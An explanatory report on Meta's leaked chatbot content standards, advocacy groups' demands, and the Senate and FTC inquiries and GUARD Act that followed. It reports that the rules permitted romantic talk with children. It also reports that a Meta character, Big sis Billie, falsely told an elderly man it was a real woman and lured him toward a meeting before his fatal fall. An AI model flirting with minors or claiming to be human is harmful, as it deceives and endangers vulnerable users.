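# The Tech Oversight Project and the calls to investigate Meta's AI chatbot rules for minors

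## What the leaked Meta document allowed

Reuters reported on 14 August 2025 that Meta's internal rules allowed its AI chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children (*Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*). The Tech Oversight Project, a US advocacy group that campaigns against the power of large tech companies, called the rules "a new low for Meta" in its newsletter and cited them as a reason to hold the company to account (*Chatbots Put Hill on High Alert, Competition EO Repealed*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, called for an immediate investigation and opened one the next day (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *'Kids Deserve Protection'*, 2025).

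Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and has built chatbots into all three. Meta AI is a general assistant, while AI characters are chatbots with their own personas, such as an older sister who offers advice. According to *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a companion piece to the Reuters story by the same reporter, there were thousands of chatbots on Meta's platforms. Users had made most of them by customising a Meta template. On Facebook and Instagram, they appear in the same inbox as messages from friends, and in August 2025 anyone aged 13 or over could talk to them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said publicly that most people have far fewer friends than they would like, and he expected digital companions to supplement human relationships. A chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support is usually called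 a companion chatbot.

### What the document was for

GenAI: Content Risk Standards, a Meta document of more than 200 pages, set out which chatbot replies were acceptable for the staff and contractors who built and trained the company's generative AI products. It covered Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The trainers needed shared standards because a generative chatbot composes each reply afresh. Nobody at the company can check a reply before a user reads it, so the company can only train the system towards some kinds of reply and away from others.

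Much of the document explained the rules through examples, pairing a possible user request with an acceptable and an unacceptable response. One example was a request for a picture of the singer Taylor Swift topless, covering her breasts with her hands. Horwitz reported that the acceptable image showed Swift holding a very large fish, while the unacceptable one was roughly what the user presumably wanted.

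The standards also allowed a good deal on other sensitive subjects, within limits. They barred hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people based on protected characteristics. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* reports that a chatbot could therefore argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, though it could not dehumanise them. A chatbot could not give definitive medical advice, but it could tell a user that quartz crystals are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, because no Meta policy required information to be accurate. The standards allowed an image of a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not one of him attacking her with it.

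The document set rules for what Meta's own software may write, unlike the rules social media companies have long had for what their users may post. Evelyn Douek, an assistant professor at Stanford Law School who studies how technology companies regulate speech, pointed to that difference when Reuters asked her about the document. In the Reuters story, which Global News ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, she said that legally "we don't have the answers yet", but she thought the question was clearly different morally, ethically and technically.

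According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. Reuters did not report when they were approved or how long they had been in force, and Hawley asked Meta in his letter to disclose both. The departments approved a text that included the passages on children, although the text was so long that their approval does not prove any particular lawyer or ethicist read those passages. Staff messages from March 2024, which a court filing later made public, also mention "Romance AI chatbots" for users under 18, according to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*.

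Reuters said it had reviewed the document but did not explain how it obtained it. The word "leaked" comes from other accounts, including Bellan (2025), *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed the document's authenticity. After Reuters sent the company questions earlier in August, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirtation and romantic roleplay with children. Stone called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. Meta declined to provide the revised version. The Pulitzer Prizes later honoured Horwitz and a colleague, Engen Tham, for reporting on Meta's willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and AI manipulation.

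### Where the line fell for children

The reported rules on children came in pairs, each a permission followed by a limit. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* contains the wording of the first pair, and the Reuters report contains the wording of the second.

| Subject of the rule | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Age named in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a child | Talk that is "romantic or sensual" | Describing sexual actions to the child when roleplaying | None |
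| Description of a child | Terms that "evidence their attractiveness" | Terms that indicate the child is sexually desirable | Under 13 |

Gizmodo reported that the first pair of sample replies was for a user who addresses the chatbot as a lover, asks what the two of them will do that night and mentions still being in high school. Engadget printed both replies. In the acceptable one, the chatbot plays along, describing leading the student to a bed and embracing them, and promises lasting love. In the unacceptable one, it talks openly about the sex that will follow.

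Both replies treat the chatbot and the pupil as a couple, and the first implies much of what the second states, so the rules distinguished them by how explicit they were. The rules limited what the chatbot could describe to a minor but still allowed romance. The drafters may have chosen this test because reviewers can probably identify a named sexual act more consistently than they can judge where a love scene is heading. As a result, the rules permitted a love scene with a schoolchild as long as it stopped before becoming too explicit.

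The limit also applied only "when roleplaying". That might have been meant to allow factual answers to teenagers' questions about sex, but the phrase alone does not specify how a chatbot should behave outside a roleplay.

The second pair dealt with a child's looks. A chatbot could compliment a child's youthful figure as a work of art. In another example, it could tell a shirtless eight-year-old that it treasured every part of the child's body. (Hawley's letter and Jackson (2025), in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, combine phrases from these two examples, which are separate in Horwitz's text.) The drafters allowed such admiration of a young child's body but ruled out expressing physical desire for it, as in a description of the body as inviting the speaker's touch.

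The standards barred a chatbot from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. On the published wording, a chatbot could describe a 15-year-old user as attractive, since that permission covered "a child" of any age. It is unclear whether it could also describe that user as sexually desirable. The ban for children under 13 does not necessarily mean this was allowed for older ones, and another passage in the 200 pages may have dealt with teenagers. Stone told Reuters that Meta's policies prohibit content that sexualises children, which would rule it out if "children" there means everyone under 18. But a policy that strict seems hard to reconcile with the examples that the standards marked as acceptable.

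Meta admitted users from the age of 13. The document's limit therefore protected only children who were too young to be allowed access to the chatbots, and it left out the minors whom Meta did admit. The first pair of rules did cover those minors, since its example is a high-school pupil, and American pupils usually start high school at about 14. Under those rules, romance with a 15-year-old was acceptable, but a roleplay that described sexual acts was not.

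Horwitz also reported that the document placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users in person. He mentioned no exception for minors.

It is debatable how much approval the word "acceptable" implied. The document said that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". On that reading, the label meant that a contractor should not count a reply as a violation, and it left open whether anybody at Meta wanted the chatbot to give it. Horwitz's interviews suggest a more favourable attitude. Drawing on the document and on people familiar with the chatbots' training, he wrote that Meta's policies had treated romantic overtures as a feature of its products. Current and former employees told him that the policies reflected the company's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two of them described meetings in 2024 at which Zuckerberg scolded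 product managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this. The employees are unnamed, and their account concerns digital companions in general. It helps explain the standards' permissive tone, but it is not evidence that Zuckerberg asked for romance with minors.

### Permission and practice

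A rulebook like this is good evidence of what a company was willing to let its product do. In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called such documents some of the best guides to how these systems can be expected to behave, and regretted that companies keep them confidential. Meta's document shows that its written standards allowed romantic talk with a child, and that the standards had passed the company's own approval process. Meta deleted the permission only after a reporter asked about it.

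The document does not show that any chatbot ever sent such a message to a child. The drafters invented the high-school pupil and the eight-year-old to illustrate a rule. A chatbot may also never produce some of what its rules permit, because trainers have to apply the standard to sample outputs, the model has to learn the pattern from their judgements, and any filter the company runs may still block a reply.

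A chatbot may also produce what the standards forbid. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots held explicitly sexual conversations with users who claimed to be minors, which even the document Reuters saw prohibited. Stone acknowledged that Meta had enforced its prohibitions inconsistently. The standards are therefore a poor guide to what the chatbots did. Romantic exchanges with minors could have been far rarer than the permission suggests, and those that occurred could have been worse than any example in the document.

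Horwitz's companion piece documents actual chatbot outputs. It describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mental focus had never fully recovered from a stroke. An AI character called Big sis Billie flirted with him on Facebook Messenger, repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell on his way to catch a train to meet her, and he died three days later. His family gave Reuters the transcript of about a thousand words. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Big sis Billie and other AI characters and found that they still routinely offered themselves as love interests and often suggested meeting in person.

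A reader can see here what the chatbot wrote, to whom, and in response to what, but Wongbandue and the reporter were both adults. Equivalent evidence for minors would have to come from Meta's chat logs and incident reports, families, or testers posing as teenagers.

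## What the Tech Oversight Project said and asked for

When the Tech Oversight Project wrote about the leak in August 2025, it relied on the Reuters stories and offered no chat logs or tests of its own. It argued about who should be held responsible for what Meta's chatbots write. The group, whose executive director is Sacha Haworth, campaigns on competition law as well as children's safety. In October 2024, according to its *News & Updates*, it applauded the US Justice Department's proposals for breaking up Google and a Maryland law to protect children online. On its *Youth Online Safety* page, the group states its aim in that area as product design standards that protect young people's safety, privacy and wellbeing.

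Haworth already distrusted Meta's promises. In January 2024, when Meta announced new resources for young users, the Tech Oversight Project dismissed the announcement as nearly identical to one from 2019. Haworth called such promises "lip service" and said that Meta's senior executives refused to make fundamental changes. She instead wanted lawmakers to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a US bill that would require platforms to take care to protect minors when designing their products, and similar "Kids Code" bills in the states.

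### A demand to Meta before the leak

The group made its most far-reaching demand about Meta's chatbots three months before the Reuters report. On 7 May 2025 it joined more than 80 organisations in a letter to Zuckerberg. Fairplay (2025), a nonprofit that opposes marketing to children, coordinated and published the letter. The signatories demanded that Meta immediately stop offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18. They also wanted it to withdraw any companion chatbot that imitated a child or teenager, whatever the user's age.

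The signatories wrote after the Wall Street Journal's April report on sexual conversations between Meta's chatbots and users who said they were minors. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal had responded to the same report with a narrower demand. They told Meta to stop deploying chatbots that can have sexual or romantic conversations with minors, according to Fairplay's *Over 80 organizations call on Meta to stop harming kids* (2025). Meta could have met that demand by changing how its chatbots behave, but the signatories wrote that no promises about safety, parental controls or guardrails would be enough.

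The Journal's findings support the senators' demand at least as well as the signatories'. The findings showed that Meta's safeguards had failed, which is a reason to repair them or to doubt that Meta will. To justify removing even a well-behaved companion, the signatories also had to argue that the companionship itself harms minors. They argued that minors are more likely than adults to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that behaves like a person. They cited studies of dependence in adults and inferred that children would cope worse. The inference is plausible, but the letter contains little direct evidence about how often minors become dependent. The signatories also cited lawsuits and press reports that linked companion chatbots to serious harm and death among minors.

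### What the group asked for after the leak

An issue of the group's newsletter, apparently from late August 2025, is its only known statement on the leaked rules from that month. In it, the Tech Oversight Project quoted Blackburn, who said the Reuters report showed why Congress needed to pass KOSA, but made no demand of its own on Congress. The group presumably agreed with her, because Haworth had been calling for the bill since at least January 2024.

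It also did not ask regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, or state attorneys general to investigate the rules. But it reported with evident satisfaction that Hawley had called for an investigation "and then, opened one".

Two months later, the group did ask a regulator to investigate Meta's chatbots, but over a different practice. On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its chatbots to personalise their ads and content. The Tech Oversight Project was one of 36 organisations behind EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025). They asked the FTC to open a formal investigation under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and to make Meta suspend the plan in the meantime.

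The signatories based part of their case on a 2020 FTC privacy order against Facebook. The order requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of every new or modified use of consumer data, and the signatories argued that using private chats for advertising was clearly such a use. They also wanted the FTC to finish amendments it had proposed in 2023, which would bar Meta from making money from minors' data except for limited purposes such as security. The letter concerns privacy and advertising and does not raise the rules on romantic talk with children.

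### Growth and engagement

In the August newsletter, the group presented the leaked rules as the latest product of a "dirty playbook" in which Meta plays down risks, denies responsibility and pursues growth at all costs. The newsletter gave no earlier examples, but the May letter did. Citing a lawsuit by Massachusetts, the signatories wrote that Meta's researchers had looked for growth opportunities in the vulnerabilities of the teenage brain. They added that Meta's leaders had kept like counts visible on teenagers' accounts despite internal research on the harm to mental health.

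Those were a plaintiff's allegations, although they drew on Meta's own documents. According to the Tech Oversight Project's *Our Work*, the first state trial over social media addiction later ended in a March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube, which Meta asked the judge to throw out. The allegations and the verdict concern social media feeds and accounts. They make it more plausible that Meta would put growth first again, but they don't show how the chatbot rules came about.

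Meta spokesman Andy Stone told The Hill, in *Meta faces backlash over ‘sensual’ chatbot conversations with children*, that examples and notes attached to the company's policies "reflect teams grappling with different hypothetical scenarios". That explanation fits a working draft better than a text that several Meta departments had approved. Shelby Knox of ParentsTogether, a parents' advocacy group, rejected the idea that the rules were an oversight and described them as "a system designed to normalize inappropriate interactions with minors". The departments' approval is evidence against an oversight, but it does not prove that anyone intended to normalise such interactions.

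The group attributed such behaviour to money. It said that if engagement with chatbots means more data, more time spent and more dependency, then the human cost is "a rounding error" compared with the profits. Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, said outright that emotional investment in a chatbot translates directly into revenue. *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025) collected her reaction and those of eight other experts.

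In August that link was largely an inference from how Meta makes money. The October announcement made it more concrete, because Meta could now use what people confided to a chatbot to help choose which ads to show them. Even so, a general incentive to keep people talking does not show that romantic chats with minors were profitable, or that anyone approved the rules for that reason.

### Section 230 and the chatbot's own words

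The most consequential part of the newsletter concerned Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for content supplied by their users. Courts may not treat a platform as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so the law will usually block a lawsuit that treats Meta as the publisher of a sexual message an adult sends to a child on Instagram. But anyone who creates or develops information "in whole or in part" counts as its provider and remains liable for it, and when Meta AI composes a message, no other user wrote the words.

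The group borrowed this argument from John Herrman of New York Magazine, who wrote that the gap between platform and user was disappearing because "the company is creating the chats itself". Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who co-wrote Section 230, told The Hill that the law "does not protect generative AI bots like this", since the company creates them entirely. He wanted Meta and Zuckerberg held fully responsible for any harm. Evelyn Douek of Stanford was more cautious and told Reuters that the legal questions were unsettled.

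She had good reasons for caution. A chatbot's reply depends partly on the user's prompt and partly on patterns in text that other people wrote, so a company can argue that others provided some of the content. Users had also made their own AI characters. If a user designs a flirtatious persona and Meta's model writes its lines, both have contributed to the result. Wyden's phrase about bots "entirely created by the company" fits Meta's own character, Big sis Billie, much better than it fits the characters users made.

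The words "in part" weaken Meta's defense because a company can lose its protection without being the sole author. Courts have often asked whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The leaked standards marked romantic talk with a child as acceptable, and that written rule looks like such a contribution, at least if a plaintiff can show that it influenced what the chatbot wrote.

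Even without immunity, Meta would be liable only if a plaintiff proved that it broke a legal duty and that the breach caused the harm. Robert Mahari, associate director of Stanford's CodeX centre for law and computing, told Hendrix that causation will often be difficult to prove. He said much of the harm comes from what users do afterwards, such as travelling to meet a companion or withdrawing from their relationships. He expected rules that mandate responsible design to work better than lawsuits.

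The newsletter's conclusion also went further than its argument. The group described the spread of chatbots as a potentially critical moment in the fight "against Section 230". But if a chatbot's words are the company's own, Section 230 already doesn't protect them, and they are no reason to remove the protection for what users post. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America asked for clarity that Section 230 does not cover AI tools, which is closer to what the argument supports. In May, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2025), a campaign group against sexual abuse and pornography, had joined with AngelQ, a children's technology company, to ask congressional leaders for hearings on Section 230 as a whole, which they said courts had routinely read as blanket immunity.

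### Vulnerable adults and other companies

The group's complaint extended beyond children and Meta. It cited the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, who had set out to meet Big sis Billie, and wrote that he "died running through a parking lot", although he died three days after his fall. Its summary otherwise agrees with Horwitz's account.

His case is strong evidence that people can act on a chatbot's claim to be a real person. Livia Garofalo, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, thought a disclaimer at the start of a conversation could not prevent this. Meta's chatbots appear with profile pictures, checkmarks and an "available" status, as friends do, and she wanted frequent, firm reminders that the chatbots are not real. Mahari doubted that a one-line disclaimer would help, partly because the chatbot may later contradict it.

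The case also shows a gap in what the group had asked for, because the ban it backed in May would have removed companion chatbots from minors' accounts but not from Wongbandue's. Mahari worried that policymakers would focus on age limits and leave adults with few safeguards. Ruchika Joshi of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that ageing or a personal crisis can make someone vulnerable who was not before. Even if only a tenth of users are vulnerable, she said, that could mean tens of millions of people.

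To show that the problem extended beyond Meta, the group cited a July 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, in which 72% of US teenagers said they had used AI companions at least once. The group offered this as evidence that teenagers "are getting hooked", but the figure cannot show this because it includes teenagers who tried a companion once as well as those who talk to one every night. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media similarly overstated the finding when he told Hendrix that 72% of teenagers had used AI "for companionship".

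About a third of the teenagers who had used AI companions reported feeling uncomfortable with something a companion had said or done. That is roughly a quarter of all US teenagers, although the figure covers companions in general, not just Meta's.

Two claims in the newsletter do not hold up. One is that the leaked documents reveal that Meta lets chatbots "proactively reach out to vulnerable users", including millions of minors. Reuters described no such rule, and in each example it reported, the chatbot is replying to a user's request. The idea of chatbots that start conversations was already circulating. The October letter to the FTC cites a July 2025 forecast by the research firm eMarketer in connection with the suggestion that unprompted messages could "dramatically boost engagement". The group seems to have confused that idea with what was in the leak.

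It also called Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, "Amazon-linked" without explaining the link. The company's best-known tie is to Google, which licensed its technology and hired its founders in 2024. Neither mistake affects the argument about the rules. A more relevant omission is that the group did not tell readers Meta had already deleted the passages and called them erroneous.

### What other groups demanded

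After the leak, several organisations that had signed the May letter made more specific demands than the Tech Oversight Project did. Sarah Gardner, chief executive of the child safety group Heat Initiative, did not take Meta's word that it had removed the passages, and told Bellan that Meta must immediately release the updated guidelines so that parents could read them. Meta could have done this within a day, and anyone could have checked whether it had. Publication would have given outside testers rules to measure the chatbots against, though it would not have shown that the chatbots obeyed them.

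Other groups turned to lawmakers. NCOSE's *Congress Needs to Enact AI Safeguards* (2025), published the day after the leak, asked Congress to prioritise AI safety regulation. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an AI policy group, called for a ban on AI companions for minors and wanted developers to publish their internal safety test results before offering advanced systems to minors. He saw the issue as urgent because young people once had to seek out and download an app such as Replika to find a companion, whereas Meta was putting companions into apps they already used.

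Torney also wanted a ban, and named two California bills, AB 1064 and SB 243, as the right kind of approach. Two weeks after the leak, Common Sense Media (2025) extended the objection from companion chatbots to Meta's general assistant, recommending that nobody under 18 use Meta AI.

Winters came closest to asking regulators to act on the leak. He said the FTC and state attorneys general already had the tools to enforce laws against unfair and deceptive practices and should use them. In June 2025, his organisation and other groups had already asked the same authorities to investigate chatbots that pose as mental health professionals, in Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025).

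In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that blanket bans and age verification did not work for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose instead prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

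The May signatories had rejected parental controls in advance because they did not trust Meta to run them. The leaked rules strengthen that objection, since parental controls can do little if Meta's own standards treat a love scene with a schoolchild as acceptable. The rules are much weaker evidence on whether a properly restrained companion would be bad for a teenager, and the case for a ban for all minors depends heavily on that question.

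### The laws it later endorsed

On 30 April 2026 the group endorsed the GUARD Act, a Senate bill led by Hawley and Blumenthal to restrict companion chatbots for minors, and joined a coalition of more than 60 organisations supporting it. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously the same day. The bill would impose limits of the kind the group had asked Meta to adopt voluntarily a year earlier.

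The Tech Oversight Project's May 2026 newsletter, *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*, criticised Colorado's new chatbot legislation as the industry's own and promoted a rally for the Senate version of KOSA. In June the group opposed a rival child safety bill in the House of Representatives. Its *44 AGs Oppose the House's Industry-Written KIDS Act* reports that 44 state attorneys general from both parties had also opposed the bill.

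The group did support a chatbot bill in New York. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill (S.9051/A.10379) and developed it with the state's attorney general, Letitia James. Both houses passed it unanimously. On 5 June 2026, the group called it "nation-leading" and urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it.

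## What Hawley's investigation and other official inquiries sought and obtained

Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, asked Meta for documents the day after Reuters reported on the leaked rules. Campaign groups could only urge Meta to explain the rules, whereas Congress and the FTC can compel a company to hand over records. Most of the officials who wrote to Meta in August and September 2025 did not use that power.

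### Hawley's letter of 15 August 2025

In his letter to Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) said the subcommittee would look into two questions: whether the company's generative AI makes it possible to exploit or deceive children, or to harm them in other criminal ways, and whether the company had given the public or regulators a false picture of its safeguards. He also wanted to know who had approved the rules, how long they had been in effect and what Meta had done since. He gave the company five weeks, until 19 September, to produce five categories of documents.

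The question about misleading people is probably easier to answer from documents, because it only requires comparing what Meta said with what it knew. The question about criminal harm would require evidence of what chatbots wrote to children, and a law that the messages broke. Federal laws against enticing minors target people who act knowingly, so they are hard to apply to messages that software composes.

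Hawley first asked for every draft, marked-up copy and final version of GenAI: Content Risk Standards, including regional variants and the policies that came before and after it. Dated drafts could show when the permission for romantic talk entered the text and whether anyone objected. If they showed that staff had debated the wording over several rounds, Andy Stone's claim that the passages were erroneous would be hard to believe. The replacement text, which Meta had declined to release, could show whether the new rules cover users aged 13 to 17.

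A second category concerned enforcement. Hawley wanted a list of the products the standards governed, the guidelines for evaluators, the known gaps, and the specifications of Meta's classifiers, which are programs that flag or block certain content. He also asked how Meta detects romantic exchanges with users under 18 and what it does when it doesn't know a user's age. These records could show whether the permission had any effect on the chatbots.

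Hawley came closest to asking for what the chatbots had written to minors when he requested risk reviews and incident reports. He sought safety reviews, incident logs and reports from red teams (testers who try to provoke a system into misbehaving) that mentioned minors, romantic roleplay, meetings in person, medical advice or self-harm. But an incident log contains only what somebody noticed, and Hawley did not ask for a sample of the conversations. He also requested anything that staff had prepared for senior leaders on these risks, which could show what Zuckerberg knew. The unnamed employees who spoke to Reuters had left that unclear.

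To examine whether Meta had misled people, Hawley requested drafts, talking points and statements to users, advertisers, app stores, the FTC and Congress about the safety of minors and the limits on medical advice. The leak contained no such material.

The last category was the "decision trail" for removing or revising any part of the standards: who decided, when, why, and what changed in the products. This would show whether Meta had changed its chatbots or only its document. Hawley did not ask here who first approved the rules, although he had promised to find out. Investigators would have to work that out from the drafts.

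He also told Meta to preserve all relevant material immediately, including Slack messages, texts and anything on personal devices that employees used for work. Meta had just deleted the passages in question from its rules, so older copies and related messages were the best evidence of how they got there.

### What a request can and cannot compel

Hawley's letter did not mention a subpoena. A request from a subcommittee chairman has political weight, but a company breaks no law by ignoring it or sending only part of the material. A subpoena is a legal order. If a company defies one, the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce it or refer the refusal to the Justice Department for prosecution as contempt of Congress.

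Even a voluntary request has some legal consequences. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a congressional investigation or to corruptly destroy documents to obstruct one. Meta could therefore choose, within limits, what to send, but it risked prosecution if it made up answers or destroyed drafts. The main weakness of a request is that outsiders cannot tell whether the company has sent everything.

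Meta reportedly missed the 19 September deadline and blamed a problem with transmitting its documents. If that explanation is right, the company had at least some material ready to send, but we can't tell from the explanation how much it had or which of the five categories the material covered.

### The hearing and the requests to five companies

By then Hawley had widened the investigation. On 16 September his subcommittee heard from three parents and from experts on AI safety and psychology. One mother, who testified as Jane Doe, said her son had changed within months of downloading Character.AI, an app rated for ages 12 and over. He had panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and cut his arm open in front of his family, according to *ICYMI* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). Zuckerberg declined an invitation to testify, and Hawley invited him again after the hearing.

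Two of the three parents' cases involved Character.AI and the third involved ChatGPT, so their testimony did not show what Meta's chatbots had said to minors. It was evidence that companion-like conversations can seriously harm teenagers, and it gave Hawley good reason to look at the whole industry.

Two days later, Hawley sent document requests to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). In the new letter to Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) wrote that more than 70% of American children were now using AI chatbots. He gave no source, but the figure resembles the one in the Common Sense Media survey of teenagers.

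The letter came with an annex of 14 items, due on 17 October. Some went beyond the requests in the August letter. Hawley asked each company to identify every instance in which its chatbots had encouraged, or failed to block, content related to self-harm, suicide, eating disorders, grooming or other sexual interactions with minors. A full answer from Meta would do much to show whether its chatbots had done in practice what the leaked rules permitted. He also asked whether anyone had suppressed, delayed or discontinued research on harm to children, which design features were meant to increase the time people spend with a chatbot, and how many hours minors spent on each platform, with the hours between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. counted separately.

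Staff appear to have assembled the annex quickly for several companies at once. It contains requests for user numbers by "plan type", which suits a subscription service like ChatGPT better than Meta's free chatbots. Another item concerns users "in the State" who entered a birth date that made them under 13 and changed it within an hour. The phrase "in the State" makes little sense in a Senate letter, and the item may come from a state's legal demand. Imprecise questions matter in a voluntary request because a reluctant company can answer them narrowly.

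Hawley offered to discuss confidentiality agreements, so his staff may hold documents that the public has not seen. As of early December 2026, neither he nor Meta appears to have published what the company produced. No subpoena to Meta over the chatbot rules has become public, nor has a final report. The Senate has not publicly established who approved the rules or how long they were in force.

### Letters from other senators and the attorneys general

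Two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, led separate letters to Meta. Markey wanted the company to stop giving minors any access to its chatbots. He had urged Zuckerberg in 2023 to hold back the chatbots until Meta understood their effects on young users, and he wrote in September 2025 that events had proved him right. Democrats were in the Senate minority, so neither man could issue a subpoena on his own. Their letters do not seem to have led to the release of any significant new documents.

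The attorneys general of 44 US jurisdictions wrote to Meta and about a dozen other AI companies on 25 August 2025. They cited the Reuters report and warned: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." As with the senators' letters, the companies did not have to reply. The signatories had much more power behind them, though. A state attorney general can usually demand documents under consumer protection law before filing a lawsuit, and can then obtain more through the courts. The letter is best understood as notice that they might do so, and it makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody had warned it. (This was not the letter of June 2026 against the House child safety bill.)

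### The FTC's compulsory study

The FTC went further than any of the letter-writers when, on 11 September 2025, it ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Meta owns Instagram, so it received two of the seven.

The FTC acted under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to demand written answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can go to court if a company doesn't respond. It asked the companies how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and how they enforce age limits. The question about money bears on the Tech Oversight Project's claim that Meta profits from dependency, because internal figures could show whether longer conversations bring in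 more revenue.

The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the study by early December 2026, which is not unusual. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not report until September 2024. That report combined much of what the companies had disclosed, so even a thorough chatbot report may not reveal what Meta in particular knew or did. The study could still lead to an enforcement case, in which the FTC would have to make specific allegations.

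CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, from September 2026, covers a separate investigation that did not result from the companion study.

### What the GUARD Act would require

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, eleven days after the second deadline for documents. The Senate Judiciary Committee amended the bill before passing it unanimously on 30 April 2026. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

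The bill now before the U.S. Congress defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. The chatbot must also do at least one of the following: express persistent affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Companies would have to bar minors from using companions. On the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, they would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. Companies could check an official identity document, rely on age information from a bank, app store or operating system, or use another commercially reasonable method, but a typed-in birth date would not be enough.

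Separate rules would apply to almost all chatbots, except those limited to a narrow purpose. Companies could be fined for offering a chatbot when they know, or recklessly disregard, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, describes such conduct to them erotically, or induces them to harm themselves or others. Every chatbot would have to disclose at the start of a conversation that it is not human, and none could claim to be a person or a licensed professional.

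Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025) contains both the original bill and the committee's version, which differ considerably.

| Provision | As introduced, October 2025 | As approved by the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of any covered chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Sexual content offence | The chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting or encouraging minors | The chatbot engages minors in explicit conduct or erotically describes or depicts it to them |
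| Maximum penalty per violation | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| US Attorney General's power to issue subpoenas | Included | Removed |

In the leaked example of a love scene with a high-school pupil, the criminal offence probably would not cover the reply that Meta's standards marked as acceptable, because the offence relies on a federal definition of sexually explicit conduct that is limited to specific acts and displays. The ban on companions could cover the reply, since a chatbot that plays the pupil's lover shows affection, though a company might argue that a single scene is not a sustained relationship. The ban would much more clearly cover an AI character with a lasting romantic persona.

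The rule against chatbots claiming to be human would also protect adults such as Thongbue Wongbandue. But the committee dropped the reminders every half hour, which were closer to what Livia Garofalo of Data & Society had recommended after his death.

At the close of the September hearing, Hawley said that AI companies would not change until they had to face a jury. He was promoting a bill, separate from the GUARD Act, that would let victims sue. The GUARD Act gives parents no right to sue. Under that act, the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and state attorneys general could ask a court to order a company to stop.

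### The objections to the bill

The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad. Part of the difficulty is the definition of a companion. Meta's AI characters fit it easily, but Meta AI, the general assistant, is a harder case because a teenager may tell it about a breakup and receive a sympathetic reply. Whether that counts as simulating an "emotional interaction" would depend on how courts and the Attorney General read the phrase. A cautious company might require proof of age for its general assistant or make the assistant's replies less sympathetic for everyone.

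The committee answered some of this criticism by limiting age checks to AI companions. The original bill would have required adults to prove their age even to ask a general chatbot for a recipe. The objection still applies to adults who use companions, because a company cannot keep minors out without checking everyone's age. Some adults lack suitable documents, and others may not want their identity linked to intimate conversations.

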